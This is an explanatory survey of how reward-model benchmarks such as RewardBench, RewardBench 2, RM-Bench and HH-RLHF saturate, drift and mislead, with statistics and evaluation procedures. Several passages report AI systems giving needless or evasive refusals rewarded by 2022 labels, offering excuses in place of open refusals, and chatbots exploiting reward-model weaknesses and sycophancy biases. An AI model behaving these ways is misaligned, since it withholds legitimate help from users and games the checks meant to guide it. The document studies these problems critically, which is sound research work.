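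The earlier bunching may have come less from the questions than from similarities among the models, since closely related models get similar scores on any test. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of RewardBench's top 20 models directly or indirectly used the same base model or had very similar training data. It cites Skywork's own first release for the shared base. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied ten open models ranked between 3rd and 40th on the leaderboard in September 2025, all built on Gemma 2 or a Llama 3 model.

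### Higher scores without better judging

The Skywork team compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and newer benchmarks. Scores on RewardBench and the newer benchmarks were positively correlated overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, scores on the others could rise, fall or stay the same. The table illustrates this with scores from the paper, including those of two general-purpose models. The last column averages six newer tests: RewardBench 2, the two parts of PPE, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RMB. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues introduced the last of these, a set of pairs from 49 real-world scenarios, in *RMB* (2024).

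| Judge | RewardBench | Average of six newer tests |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 70.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 67.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 76.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 65.1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 63.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 68.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest RewardBench score, almost 11 points below LDL-Reward, but it beats LDL-Reward on the newer tests. LDL-Reward leads the Qwen3 8B model by 1.3 points on RewardBench but trails it by ten on the newer tests. Someone choosing between those two by RewardBench score would have picked the worse model, unless leakage inflated the Qwen3 model's scores on the newer tests.

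*Skywork-Reward-V2* also describes the correlations between benchmarks as weak, but their strength depends heavily on which judges are compared. Across the eight older open reward models in the paper's main table, the correlation between scores on PPE's human votes and RewardBench 2 is 0.80 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none). Adding just GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowers it to 0.17, because both do well on the votes and poorly on RewardBench 2.

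The same pattern appears in the results of Malik and colleagues, who tested 17 reward models on both sets. The correlation is 0.89 across all 17 but 0.46 without three that they had deliberately made bad by training on reversed labels. A few very bad models produce a high correlation because they score low on every benchmark. A published correlation is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks rank good reward models in the same order, and it is more useful to recompute it for the models being considered.

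### What RewardBench 2 changed

Malik and colleagues replaced most of the old prompts. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unpublished requests from real users, and the team checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. The responses come from 20 models and some human writers. In five of the six domains, one of every four responses is correct, so guessing gets 25%.

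- Factuality (475 prompts) has one accurate response and three with errors.
- Precise Instruction Following (160) adds a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u", which a program can check. All four responses to a prompt come from the same model, so that general quality doesn't decide the outcome.
- Math (183) covers problems from school to university level, and the team checked every item by hand.
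- Safety (450) tests when to refuse, and leaves out questions on which reasonable people differ.
- Focus (495) includes responses that miss the point of the request because their author was answering an altered version.
- Ties (102) has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A judge should rank every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

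Scores fell by about 20 points on average. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model dropped from 94.3% to 75.3%. Part of that drop comes from the format, which requires a model to rank the correct response above three incorrect ones instead of one. If a model gets each comparison right with probability 0.943 and the comparisons are independent, it gets all three right with probability 0.943³, or 84%. The true figure would be higher because the comparisons share a correct response, so a model that gets one right is more likely to get the others right. The format therefore explains at most about 10 of the 19 points, and harder or less familiar material has to explain the rest.

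### How much room RewardBench 2 has left

The highest score in Malik and colleagues' results is 84.1%, from a Skywork V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Skywork reports 86.5% for its flagship. A Stanford database with results for 188 models on the test by Malik and colleagues lists it as not saturated. That is right for the overall score. First and fifth place are 4.6 points apart, and the margin of error on that difference is about 3.0 points. (It would be 2.5 if every prompt counted equally, but the six domains have equal weight, and three of them are small.)

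The individual domains vary more. The next table compares the best and fifth-best results in each domain among the 21 leading judges. The margins apply to the difference between two judges and are only approximate for Ties, which has its own scoring rule.

| Domain | Best | Fifth | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 87.2 | 81.3 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Precise Instruction Following | 66.3 | 54.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
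| Math | 89.8 | 75.0 | 14.8 | 7.7 |
| Safety | 96.9 | 94.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Ties | 90.6 | 86.2 | 4.4 | 8.8 |

Focus is saturated and Safety is nearly saturated, so half of the prompts now do little to separate the leading judges. Ties doesn't separate them either, but its 102 prompts are too few to show whether the judges are equal. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in Math and Precise Instruction Following, so a future rise in the overall score will probably reflect progress in those two skills.

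The general-purpose judges in these results, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, so users would need to run current models to know whether scores still have room to rise. Developers have also begun to tune judges on the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 100 prompts from each of five domains to improve its judging instructions and tested on the remaining 1,263. The split is sound, but the resulting average omits Ties and the 500 tuning prompts, so it isn't comparable with a leaderboard score.

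### Best-of-N sampling and training

A benchmark for reward models should predict how well they perform in use. One use is best-of-N sampling, in which a chat model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one to show. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks, then had 113 reward models each pick one response per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the accuracy of its picks was 0.87.

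A downstream check can saturate too. The researchers had also tried using stronger models to write the responses, but so many of the 16 responses were then correct that it hardly mattered which one the reward model chose.

Training gave a different result. The researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning method that repeatedly adjusts a model, called the policy, towards responses the reward model scores highly. Before PPO, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table groups the results.

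| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-N | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu family, trained on data similar to the policy's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three from the Tulu family that scored badly | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained only on Skywork's data | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

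In the top row, reward models that differed by 19 points on RewardBench 2 produced almost equally good trained models, and the best trained model came from a reward model that scored only 55.6%. The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and made the best picks, yet training with them barely improved the policy. One scored 72.9% but raised the average by only 0.4 points. Repeating the training with a different penalty for straying from the original model didn't close the gap.

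The two families are closely related, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model, not simply download the reward model with the highest score. For a team comparing reward models across generations, a newer one's higher score is thus no evidence that it will train the next chatbot better, unless the reward model and chatbot are equally well matched in each generation.

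### Three standards for a good benchmark

Researchers disagree about what makes a fixed preference dataset valid. Some want it to match human choices, some want it to favor correct answers, and some say only the quality of the models trained with the reward model matters.

Frick and colleagues hold the last view and tested it directly. They picked nine reward models that did well on RewardBench and had each one choose between responses to the same 8,000 prompts. They used direct preference optimisation to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each model's choices. In September 2024, users of Chatbot Arena compared the nine copies and three models without this training, not knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

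The best copy scored 1216 on the site's scale, against 1178 for the untrained Llama, so it would win about 55% of their contests. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. One of the four was trained using Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, RewardBench's leader at the time. Among the nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with users' judgments.

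PPE did better, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on its 16,038 human votes was the best predictor, ahead of accuracy on questions with known answers. A reward model's ability to rank 20 chatbots from best to worst predicted almost nothing, even though many reward models did it well. The researchers suggest that training depends on getting individual pairs right, and that averaging over thousands of pairs hides mistakes on individual ones. A reward model's scores in its weaker categories also predicted the outcome better than its average score, perhaps because the chatbot learns to exploit any weakness.

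With nine models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The human votes also had an advantage because the training prompts, test pairs and final verdicts mostly came from the same website. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final verdicts for style, the votes predicted them slightly less well, while the questions with known answers did as well as before.

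Other teams report similar results with different methods. According to slides from the Fudan NLP Lab, whose researchers built RMB, RMB scores correlate positively with the quality of the trained models, while RewardBench scores correlate poorly. The best predictor was the part of RMB in which a judge must pick one winner from a list. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) trained chatbots with ten reward models and found correlations above 0.8 between the reward models' scores on its benchmark and the chatbots' win rates. But those reward models were built from only two base models and differed mainly in how much training data they had, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More data could raise both the benchmark scores and the win rates, so the correlation may not hold for reward models that differ in other ways.

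Malik and colleagues used correctness as the standard because human preferences are subjective and a developer may not want to optimise for them. This works best where a program or proof can check the answer. In the Factuality domain, GPT-4o labelled responses accurate or inaccurate, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. A better judge than these models could lose points for disagreeing with the remaining labels, as with GPT-4's corrections to HH-RLHF.

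Training results can't settle the dispute alone, because deciding whether the trained model is better still requires votes, correct answers or another judge. The results also depend on the policy and the training method. Human choices are the right standard for measuring drift, because drift is defined by what people want. Items with correct answers are a useful control, since changing tastes don't affect those answers. Training results matter only if the team uses the judge for training.

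### Biases that a high score can hide

None of these standards guarantees that a judge is right for good reasons. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art, in their 2026 conference paper *One Bias After Another*. They found that the models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier research that tried to fix them. They also found new biases towards particular models' styles and particular answer positions.

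Results on RM-Bench show that a reward model can have such a bias and still get an excellent score on RewardBench. In RM-Bench's Hard pairs, the wrong response has the more attractive style. Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on RewardBench but 42.1% on these pairs, and LDL-Reward scored 95.0% and 45.5%. Random guessing would get about 50% of the Hard pairs right. The problem seems to come at least partly from the training data. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a smaller Gemma model trained on Skywork's public preference data scored 42.4% on the Hard pairs and 87.6% on the Easy ones, where style favours the right response. Skywork's second flagship scored 93.5% on the Hard pairs. If that score is genuine, the bias isn't inevitable.

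### A test for saturation

The test compares the five best reward models, drawn from at least three model families, with one known to be worse, such as a much smaller model. All six get the same items and scoring formula. The test needs each model's result on every item, because overall scores don't show whether two models get the same items wrong. If the dataset can't separate even the weaker model from the top five, it has stopped working.

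The next step is to compare first and fifth place. Let b be the number of items that only the top judge gets right, c the number that only the fifth gets right, and n the total. The gap is (b − c)/n, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If two reward models judge the same 1,000 items, and only the first is right on 50 of them (b) and only the second on 30 (c), their scores are 2.0 points apart. That gap exceeds the margin of error of 1.75 points, so the models differ. If c were 35, the gap would be 1.5 points and the margin 1.8, so the models might not differ. Datasets with weighted sections need this calculation for each section.

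*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (2026) uses an index that puts the same comparison on a scale from 0 to 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (gap / standard deviation of the item-by-item differences) × n^(1/4).

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) lists the usual bands for such a saturation index: 0.7 to 0.9 is high saturation, and anything above 0.9 is very high. In the example with b = 50 and c = 30, the standard deviation is 0.282, R is 0.40 and S is 0.85. This S counts as high saturation even though the gap exceeds its margin of error, because the index multiplies by n^(1/4), while a standard significance test multiplies by n^(1/2). The index is better for tracking one dataset over time than for deciding whether two judges differ.

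To test whether the ranking is stable, users can draw a random sample the same size as the set, allowing repeats, rank the judges on it, and do this 1,000 times. If the top judge comes first in only 400 of the samples, its lead is weak evidence that it is the best. Users can also rank the judges again with one section left out at a time. If the ranking changes without Math, it mostly reflects mathematical ability.

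Scoring judges by the probability they give the correct response, not just by wins, may recover some differences, because a judge that is 95% sure of the correct response then scores higher than one that is 55% sure. But this doesn't always help. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* found that on MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning skills, switching from the answer key to a continuous measure raised the saturation index from 0.10 to 0.73, because a few extreme values outweighed the rest.

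The last step is to test each reward model in the way the team will use it. For monitoring, the test compares its scores with new human labels on a few hundred recent conversations. For selecting responses, the reward model picks the best of 16 responses from a model that often fails. For training, the test needs at least two short runs per reward model, all from the same starting model, because the difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

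| Leaders differ by more than the margin | Order holds on resampling | Downstream check agrees | What the score can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rank the leaders |
| Yes | Yes | No | Describe performance on this set only; look for leakage, bias or a mismatch with the policy |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Separate the extremes, but not neighbours |
| No | No | Yes | Screen out bad judges |
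| No | No | No | Screen out bad judges, if the known weak one still scores clearly lower |

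## Testing whether the dataset still resembles what is judged today

A preference dataset can have sound labels, no leaks and plenty of room for higher scores, and still consist of cases that judges rarely see now. People may have stopped sending prompts like the ones in it. Its responses may come from models far weaker than current ones, or its labels may follow standards that developers have since abandoned. Each possibility needs its own test because the remedies differ. New pairs can make up for outdated prompts and responses, but if standards have changed, some old labels are wrong for today's purpose.

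### What people ask for now

HH-RLHF contains short text chats. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, report that prompts in HH-RLHF's helpfulness data average 162 tokens (words or pieces of words) and chosen responses average 56. In HelpSteer3, a human preference dataset from 2025, prompts average 565 tokens and chosen responses average 389.

Current use is more varied. Anthropic (2026) reported in the March edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its Claude models, that 35% of conversations on Claude.ai involved tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks, by what they produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth.

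Those shares exclude Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose between two responses at every turn, but a single-prompt session has no turns after the first at which to choose.

The old topics haven't disappeared, though. Personal use makes up around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays and just under half at weekends, and people still ask for recipes. So HH-RLHF's cooking questions are less dated than its format. An automated classifier sorted these conversations, which all came from one company's users, so a team that runs its own chatbot would do better to rely on its own logs.

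### Judging agents that use tools

An agent is a model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, and reacting to the results. A reward model that judges an agent has to read its trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test of how well reward models judge trajectories. Its 1,171 pairs cover refusing unsafe requests, coping without a suitable tool, planning complex tasks and recovering from errors. Trajectories in the hardest planning group average about 6,500 tokens including tool descriptions, 30 times the length of an average HH-RLHF prompt and chosen response combined.

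The best judge, Qwen-Plus, got 70.0% of pairs right, averaged over seven groups. INF-ORM, which scored 95.1% on RewardBench, got 69.2%, and the Qwen3 8B version of Skywork's second release fell from 93.7% to 66.5%. Part of the drop is deliberate, because many of the rejected trajectories are near misses. The differences between groups are more informative. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals, at 84.8%, but got only 45.8% of the hard multi-turn planning pairs right. Those two groups have only 51 and 73 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of at least ten points, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

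The judges made some mistakes that could not occur on a dataset without tools. They rewarded agents for unnecessary tool calls and gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. When a user changed the request halfway through, weak judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan. Accuracy also dropped sharply on inputs longer than 32,000 tokens, although the average lengths suggest few pairs were that long.

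A panel of three language models supplied the labels, and two people independently judged 291 of the pairs. The two people agreed well with each other (Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86), but that doesn't show how often they agreed with the panel. The benchmark is good evidence that agents pose new problems for judges, but weaker evidence of how well any one judge matches people.

A newer general-purpose benchmark doesn't fill this gap. Wang and colleagues list RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench as tests of single responses without tools. *ToolRM* (2025) introduced a benchmark for single steps of tool use and found significant gaps even for leading language models and specialised reward models. In CUARewardBench (2025), the agent operates a computer and the judge sees a screenshot of each state, which a text-only dataset can't represent.

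### Better responses are harder to compare

Nearly all the responses in HH-RLHF came from 52-billion-parameter models that Anthropic was using by early 2022. The models improved while the team was collecting the data, so the dataset contains evidence of how quickly such responses become outdated. Bai and colleagues trained their final preference model on data from every stage, then tested it on held-out helpfulness pairs from each. It scored 74% on the base tranche, 70% on the rejection-sampling tranche and 67% on the online tranche, which had the best responses. Because they used the same preference model throughout, the seven-point fall comes from the pairs and their labels.

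The researchers give three explanations for their preference models' lower accuracy on pairs in which both responses score highly:

- Telling sophisticated responses apart may require a more capable judge.
- The training data contained few very good responses, so the model had little to learn from.
- Two responses that both score highly tend to have similar scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 2 predicts that people will agree with the model's choice 88% of the time, while a difference of 0.5 predicts 62%.

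Greater ability and better training data may have solved the first two problems for a current judge. The third would remain for any judge, because people split more evenly on close pairs. A judge's accuracy on HH-RLHF therefore probably overstates how often it would agree with people about two good responses from a current model. The size of the overstatement depends on which problem matters most, and the 2022 experiments don't separate their effects.

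The same problem led Bai and colleagues to collect fresh data. A chatbot trained to score well with a preference model produces responses at the top of that model's range, where the model had few training examples and its predictions are least reliable. Roughly once a week, they had crowdworkers compare responses from the best chatbot they could train, added the comparisons to the old data, and retrained both the preference model and the chatbot. Training against a preference model makes a chatbot's responses less varied, so they kept several versions in use at once.

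To check that the benefit didn't come simply from having more data, they also trained one chatbot using about 44,000 base comparisons and another using the same number drawn equally from the three tranches, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second. This shows that newer responses are valuable for training, though it doesn't directly show that they are necessary for testing. The same reason applies to testing, however, because a test with hardly any very good responses won't reveal a judge's weaknesses on them.

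### How well judges transfer between datasets

A reward model that does well on recent data may do badly on an old dataset. Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one, but they also trained reward models on the original labels for comparison. The table shows the percentage accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after training on each of three helpfulness datasets.

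| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF helpful | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF helpful | 72.6 | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0 | 79.3 | 73.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7 | 71.3 | 77.3 |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 scores almost 12 points lower on HH-RLHF than the model trained on HH-RLHF, but leads it by about the same margin on HelpSteer3. Someone who saw only the HH-RLHF scores would conclude that the HelpSteer3 model was barely better than guessing, although it is the best of the three on the newest dataset.

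Improvements on one dataset don't always transfer to another, either. After training on HelpSteer3, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model beat a 1.7-billion one by 3.5 points on that dataset but scored a point lower on HH-RLHF. With Llama models, the larger one scored higher than the smaller one on both datasets. The Qwen result alone could be chance, but it shows that scores on an old dataset can stay flat while scores on a new one rise.

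The researchers point out that these datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labelling rules, so the results can't show which difference caused the drop. The results do suggest that poor training labels aren't the main cause. Averaged over all their helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, changing the dataset lowered performance by 5.2 points even with the original labels, while using a small model's labels lowered it by a further 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the training method.

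### When the right answer changes

Labels can become outdated even if the prompts and responses are still typical. Refusals are the clearest example. Bai and colleagues noticed that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough to get a very good harmlessness score, and some of their early chatbots recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it. A model could hardly learn this from their data, because crowdworkers had always continued the conversation from the more harmful response.

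Anthropic changed its approach within the year. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) traced evasive answers to crowdworkers who had rewarded them, and aimed to train a harmless model that would explain its objections. Anthropic told crowdworkers comparing the new models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic treats needless refusal as a real drawback and wants Claude to be open about declining.

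In an invented pair in the style of HH-RLHF's red-teaming data, a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. One response is "I can't answer that." The other warns that bleach gives off toxic gas when mixed with ammonia or acids, and tells anyone who has breathed it to get fresh air and call poison control. A crowdworker looking for the more harmful response in 2022 could easily have picked the warning, because the refusal can't hurt anyone. The refusal would then be labeled "chosen", even though the warning is clearly better by Anthropic's current standard.

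A modest number of outdated labels can hide a large improvement. Suppose the right answer has changed for 100 of the 1,000 pairs in a dataset. An older judge matches 75% of the original labels, both for these pairs and for the other 900, so it is right 70% of the time by today's standard. A newer judge is right 80% of the time by today's standard in both groups, so it matches 720 of the 900 unaffected labels but only 20 of the 100 outdated ones. The newer judge therefore scores 74% on the dataset, one point below the older judge.

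| Judge | Score on the old labels | Accuracy by today's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 75% | 70% |
| Newer | 74% | 80% |

The newer judge is ten points better, yet its score is a point lower.

Newer benchmarks already penalise some of what HH-RLHF rewarded. Wang and colleagues found that judges tested on Plan-RewardBench wrongly preferred excuses, such as lacking the tools, to open refusals on policy grounds. Many of the chosen "harmless" responses in HH-RLHF fail to answer, so a judge trained to match those labels could learn to make the same mistake.

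### Whether people's own standards have moved

Written guidelines show what developers want, but ordinary users' standards may have changed more or less than the guidelines have. The 2022 paper contains a hint that users' standards can change quickly. Bai and colleagues thought crowdworkers' raised expectations might be one reason the models' Elo scores (ratings like those used in chess) had moved closer together.

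That is weak evidence, because the researchers had also stopped using top-p sampling, a setting that prevents a model from choosing very unlikely words, and they named that change as the main difference. Still, the mechanism is plausible. Someone used to good answers may find two mediocre ones equally disappointing and choose almost at random. Higher expectations would then add noise to the labels on pairs of weak answers without systematically reversing them.

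Direct evidence of change would require the same people to judge the same pairs under the same instructions several years apart. The re-annotations of HH-RLHF by Yeh and colleagues and by Dsouza and Kovatchev don't provide it, because both used new annotators and allowed answers that the original workers didn't have. They show that people now disagree with many of the labels, as people already did in 2022.

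A dataset with one fixed answer per prompt also can't test whether a judge adapts when the standard changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests this ability. For each of 1,097 starting prompts, language models wrote four responses that differed in style, such as formality, length or technical detail. The models then wrote four prompts that were more specific, each best matched by a different response. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for a short, formal response, while a request to explain it at a safety workshop for teenagers calls for a long, casual one.

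None of the 24 judging set-ups did well. The highest pairwise accuracy was 70.0%, from Skywork's Qwen3 8B model, and the best result for picking the right response out of four was 49.3%. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning often changed the judges' rankings. The Skywork model kept all four responses in the same order across three wordings in 58% of cases. A much larger Qwen model that ranked the responses in a list was almost as accurate but kept the same order in only 16%.

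*RMGAP* measures differences between requests rather than changes over time, and language models wrote all its responses and the tailored prompts. Still, its results suggest that a judge updated by putting new guidelines in its prompt may keep favouring the style it learned in training, even if it scores well on an old dataset.

### What a score on part of the work says about the rest

Suppose that an old dataset represents a share c of the cases a judge now handles, and that the judge agrees with people on a share a of those. If u is its agreement on everything else, then

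overall agreement = c × a + (1 − c) × u.

The old dataset provides no information about the agreement rate on current cases it doesn't cover, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the dataset covers 30% of current cases and agreement on those is 75%, they contribute 22.5 percentage points to overall agreement. The other cases contribute between 0 and 70 points, so overall agreement could be anywhere from 22.5% to 92.5%.

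| Share of current cases covered | Lowest overall agreement | Highest overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22.5% | 92.5% |
| 60% | 45% | 85% |
| 90% | 67.5% | 77.5% |

The width of the range is 1 − c, however many old pairs there are. Collecting more of them makes the estimate of a more precise but doesn't narrow the possible values of u.

If we assume the judge does no worse than chance elsewhere, the lower end rises from 22.5% to 57.5%. Even this assumption may be too generous, because one small Llama model got only 36% of Plan-RewardBench's hard multi-turn planning pairs right, which is below chance after allowing for the margin of error.

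The formula also applies to changes between generations. With 30% coverage, a five-point gain on the old dataset adds 1.5 points to overall agreement, and a loss of just over two points on the remaining cases cancels it. Overall agreement can therefore fall even when the score on the old dataset rises.

A fairly small number of new labels makes the estimate much more precise. If people label 400 randomly chosen cases from the uncovered 70% and the judge agrees with them on 65%, the estimate for overall agreement is 0.3 × 75% + 0.7 × 65% = 68%. With 1,000 old pairs for the covered 30%, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the range is about seven points wide instead of 70.

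### Content that may date slowly

One reply is that some judgements hardly change. Rudeness, a plain factual error or instructions for hurting someone would make a response worse in 2026, as they did in 2022. If so, maintainers could remove a dataset's outdated items and keep the stable ones.

The harmlessness results offer some support. Le and colleagues trained a Llama model on HH-RLHF's harmlessness data and tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a newer dataset that compares safer with less safe responses. It scored 92.6%, compared with 89.3% for a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own data. A Qwen model showed the same pattern. Preferred responses tend to be shorter in both datasets, but a preference for short responses can't explain the result, since always picking the shorter one would score at most about 62% on PKU-SafeRLHF. What models learn about clear harm from the 2022 data evidently still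 applies to newer pairs.

Transfer was much worse in the other direction. The Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 64.9% on HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs, while the one trained on those pairs scored 72.5%. This suggests that many of HH-RLHF's labels depend on something other than clear harm, such as noise or the crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers.

A pair from the HHH evaluation shows how factual items age. A user asks how US presidential elections work. The better response admits to not knowing and suggests a web search, while the worse one claims to have searched and gives a polished explanation with errors, such as a total of 270 electors. Bai and colleagues report that their preference models strongly preferred the worse response. The electoral college still has 538 members, so that total is still wrong. But a current chatbot may really have searched the web, so claiming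 to have done so is no longer suspicious in itself. Few people would now accept "I don't know" as an answer to such an easy question, so although the label is still correct, neither response is one that anyone would want.

People can test whether a preference pair is out of date. Before collecting any votes, testers write down why each label seems right, for example because the rejected response is rude, false, harmful or too evasive. One panel then judges every pair by the original question, and another judges it by current guidelines. If the two panels' majorities differ on a pair, the standard may have changed for that pair.

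Panels can also differ by chance. If 80% of people prefer the same response under both questions, two panels of five will still reach opposite majorities on about 11% of such pairs. Testers can measure how often this happens by having a third panel also answer the original question. If panels given the same question differ on 11% of the "false" items and panels given different questions differ on 12%, the factual labels have barely dated. If those figures are 11% and 35% for the "too evasive" items, the evasiveness labels have dated. Testers can then keep or drop whole categories, which is safer than trusting five votes on any single pair.

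### A procedure for measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of current cases for which the old dataset contains a pair with the same kind of task, comparable responses and a label that still holds. A team can estimate it in six steps.

1. Draw about 1,000 cases at random from those the judge has recently scored. The sample should span several weeks and include weekends, because use varies with the calendar. Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May.
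2. Record the task, length, number of turns, and any tools, files or images for each case. A language model can do the first sorting if people check a random part of it.
3. Use a text-similarity search to find the ten old prompts closest to each case, and have a person decide whether any of them sets the same kind of task in the same format. Sharing a topic isn't enough, since a recipe request and a 40-page catering contract are both about food.
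4. Check whether the responses are comparable. One way is to have the current chatbot answer 100 of the matching old prompts and ask people to compare its answers with the old chosen ones. If the new answers win almost every time, the old pairs test distinctions between responses that the judge no longer sees.
5. Exclude cases whose only matches belong to a category of label that has dated.
6. Divide the number of remaining cases by the size of the sample. If 600 of 1,000 cases have a matching prompt, 400 of those also have comparable responses, and 300 of those have a label that still holds, coverage is 30%, with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

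The covered cases may also occur in different proportions from the old pairs. Suppose that 60% of the old pairs are everyday questions and 40% are writing tasks, and that a judge scores 80% on the first group and 65% on the second. Its overall score is 74%. If everyday questions make up 20% of the covered cases today, weighting the scores by today's proportions gives 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 65% = 68%. This weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 1,000 pairs weighted this way are about as informative as 600 unweighted ones. If a kind of task has no old pairs, weighting can't help, and the team needs new labels, starting with the most common of the missing tasks.

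## Running a frozen dataset as a reference across model generations

Comparing model generations on a frozen dataset requires a fixed procedure, from the judge's prompt to the scoring code. It also requires some new labels, because the old ones can't show whether people's preferences have changed.

### Decisions before the first score

The testers first write down which change they want to detect, such as a five-point drop in how often the judge agrees with users about everyday questions. Preference pairs can't detect every change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three AI judges score the same frozen research proposals. Qwen 3.6 scored them about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5 did. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which response wins a pair, so a preference dataset can't detect this kind of leniency.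 A team that acts when scores cross a threshold also needs graded ratings.

The size of the change determines how many pairs the set needs. If exactly one of two judges is right on a share d of the pairs, detecting a true gap of δ between them with 80% probability takes about

7.84 × d / δ² pairs.

With d = 0.24, detecting a five-point gap takes about 750 pairs, and detecting a two-point gap takes about 4,700. Li found a similar dependence on sample size with graded ratings. A monitor that rescored one of 50 human-rated responses after every 20 new items detected a change of judge in only 7% of runs. With 200 rated responses and a check after every five items, it detected the same change in every run on one dataset and in 83% of runs on another.

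Next, the testers divide the set at random into a working part and a sealed part. Developers may use the working part as they like. Someone outside the development team tests each generation on the sealed part once, after the developers have settled on a version, because choosing among versions by their sealed scores would inflate the winner's score. Logging every run makes it possible to check later that nobody used the sealed part early.

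The testers should also keep the judging prompt fixed. When Li kept the judge model the same but told it to score more strictly, its average score for overall quality on a set of summaries fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the largest shift from changing the model. The testers should also fix the model version, the sampling settings, the order of the two responses (ideally using both orders) and the rule for reading a verdict.

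Fixed preference datasets also need a rule for scoring ties. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2, 93% of the scores were identical, and 86% of the possible pairs of proposals were tied. Suppose a judge ties on 86% of preference pairs and is right on 70% of the rest. Its accuracy is 53% if a tie counts as half a win, 10% if a tie counts as a loss, and 70% if the code drops ties.

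A fixed prompt can still suit one generation better than another. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in Mistral 3.2's scores but did not change the spread in its predecessor's. It is safer to fix two or three equivalent prompts at the start and run all of them with every generation. A gap between generations that appears with only one wording is weak evidence that the judge has become better or worse.

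### Comparing the generations

The rest of the procedure uses an invented example in which a company has a sealed set of 1,000 pairs. Its first judge scores 74% on the original labels, and the third-generation successor scores 68%.

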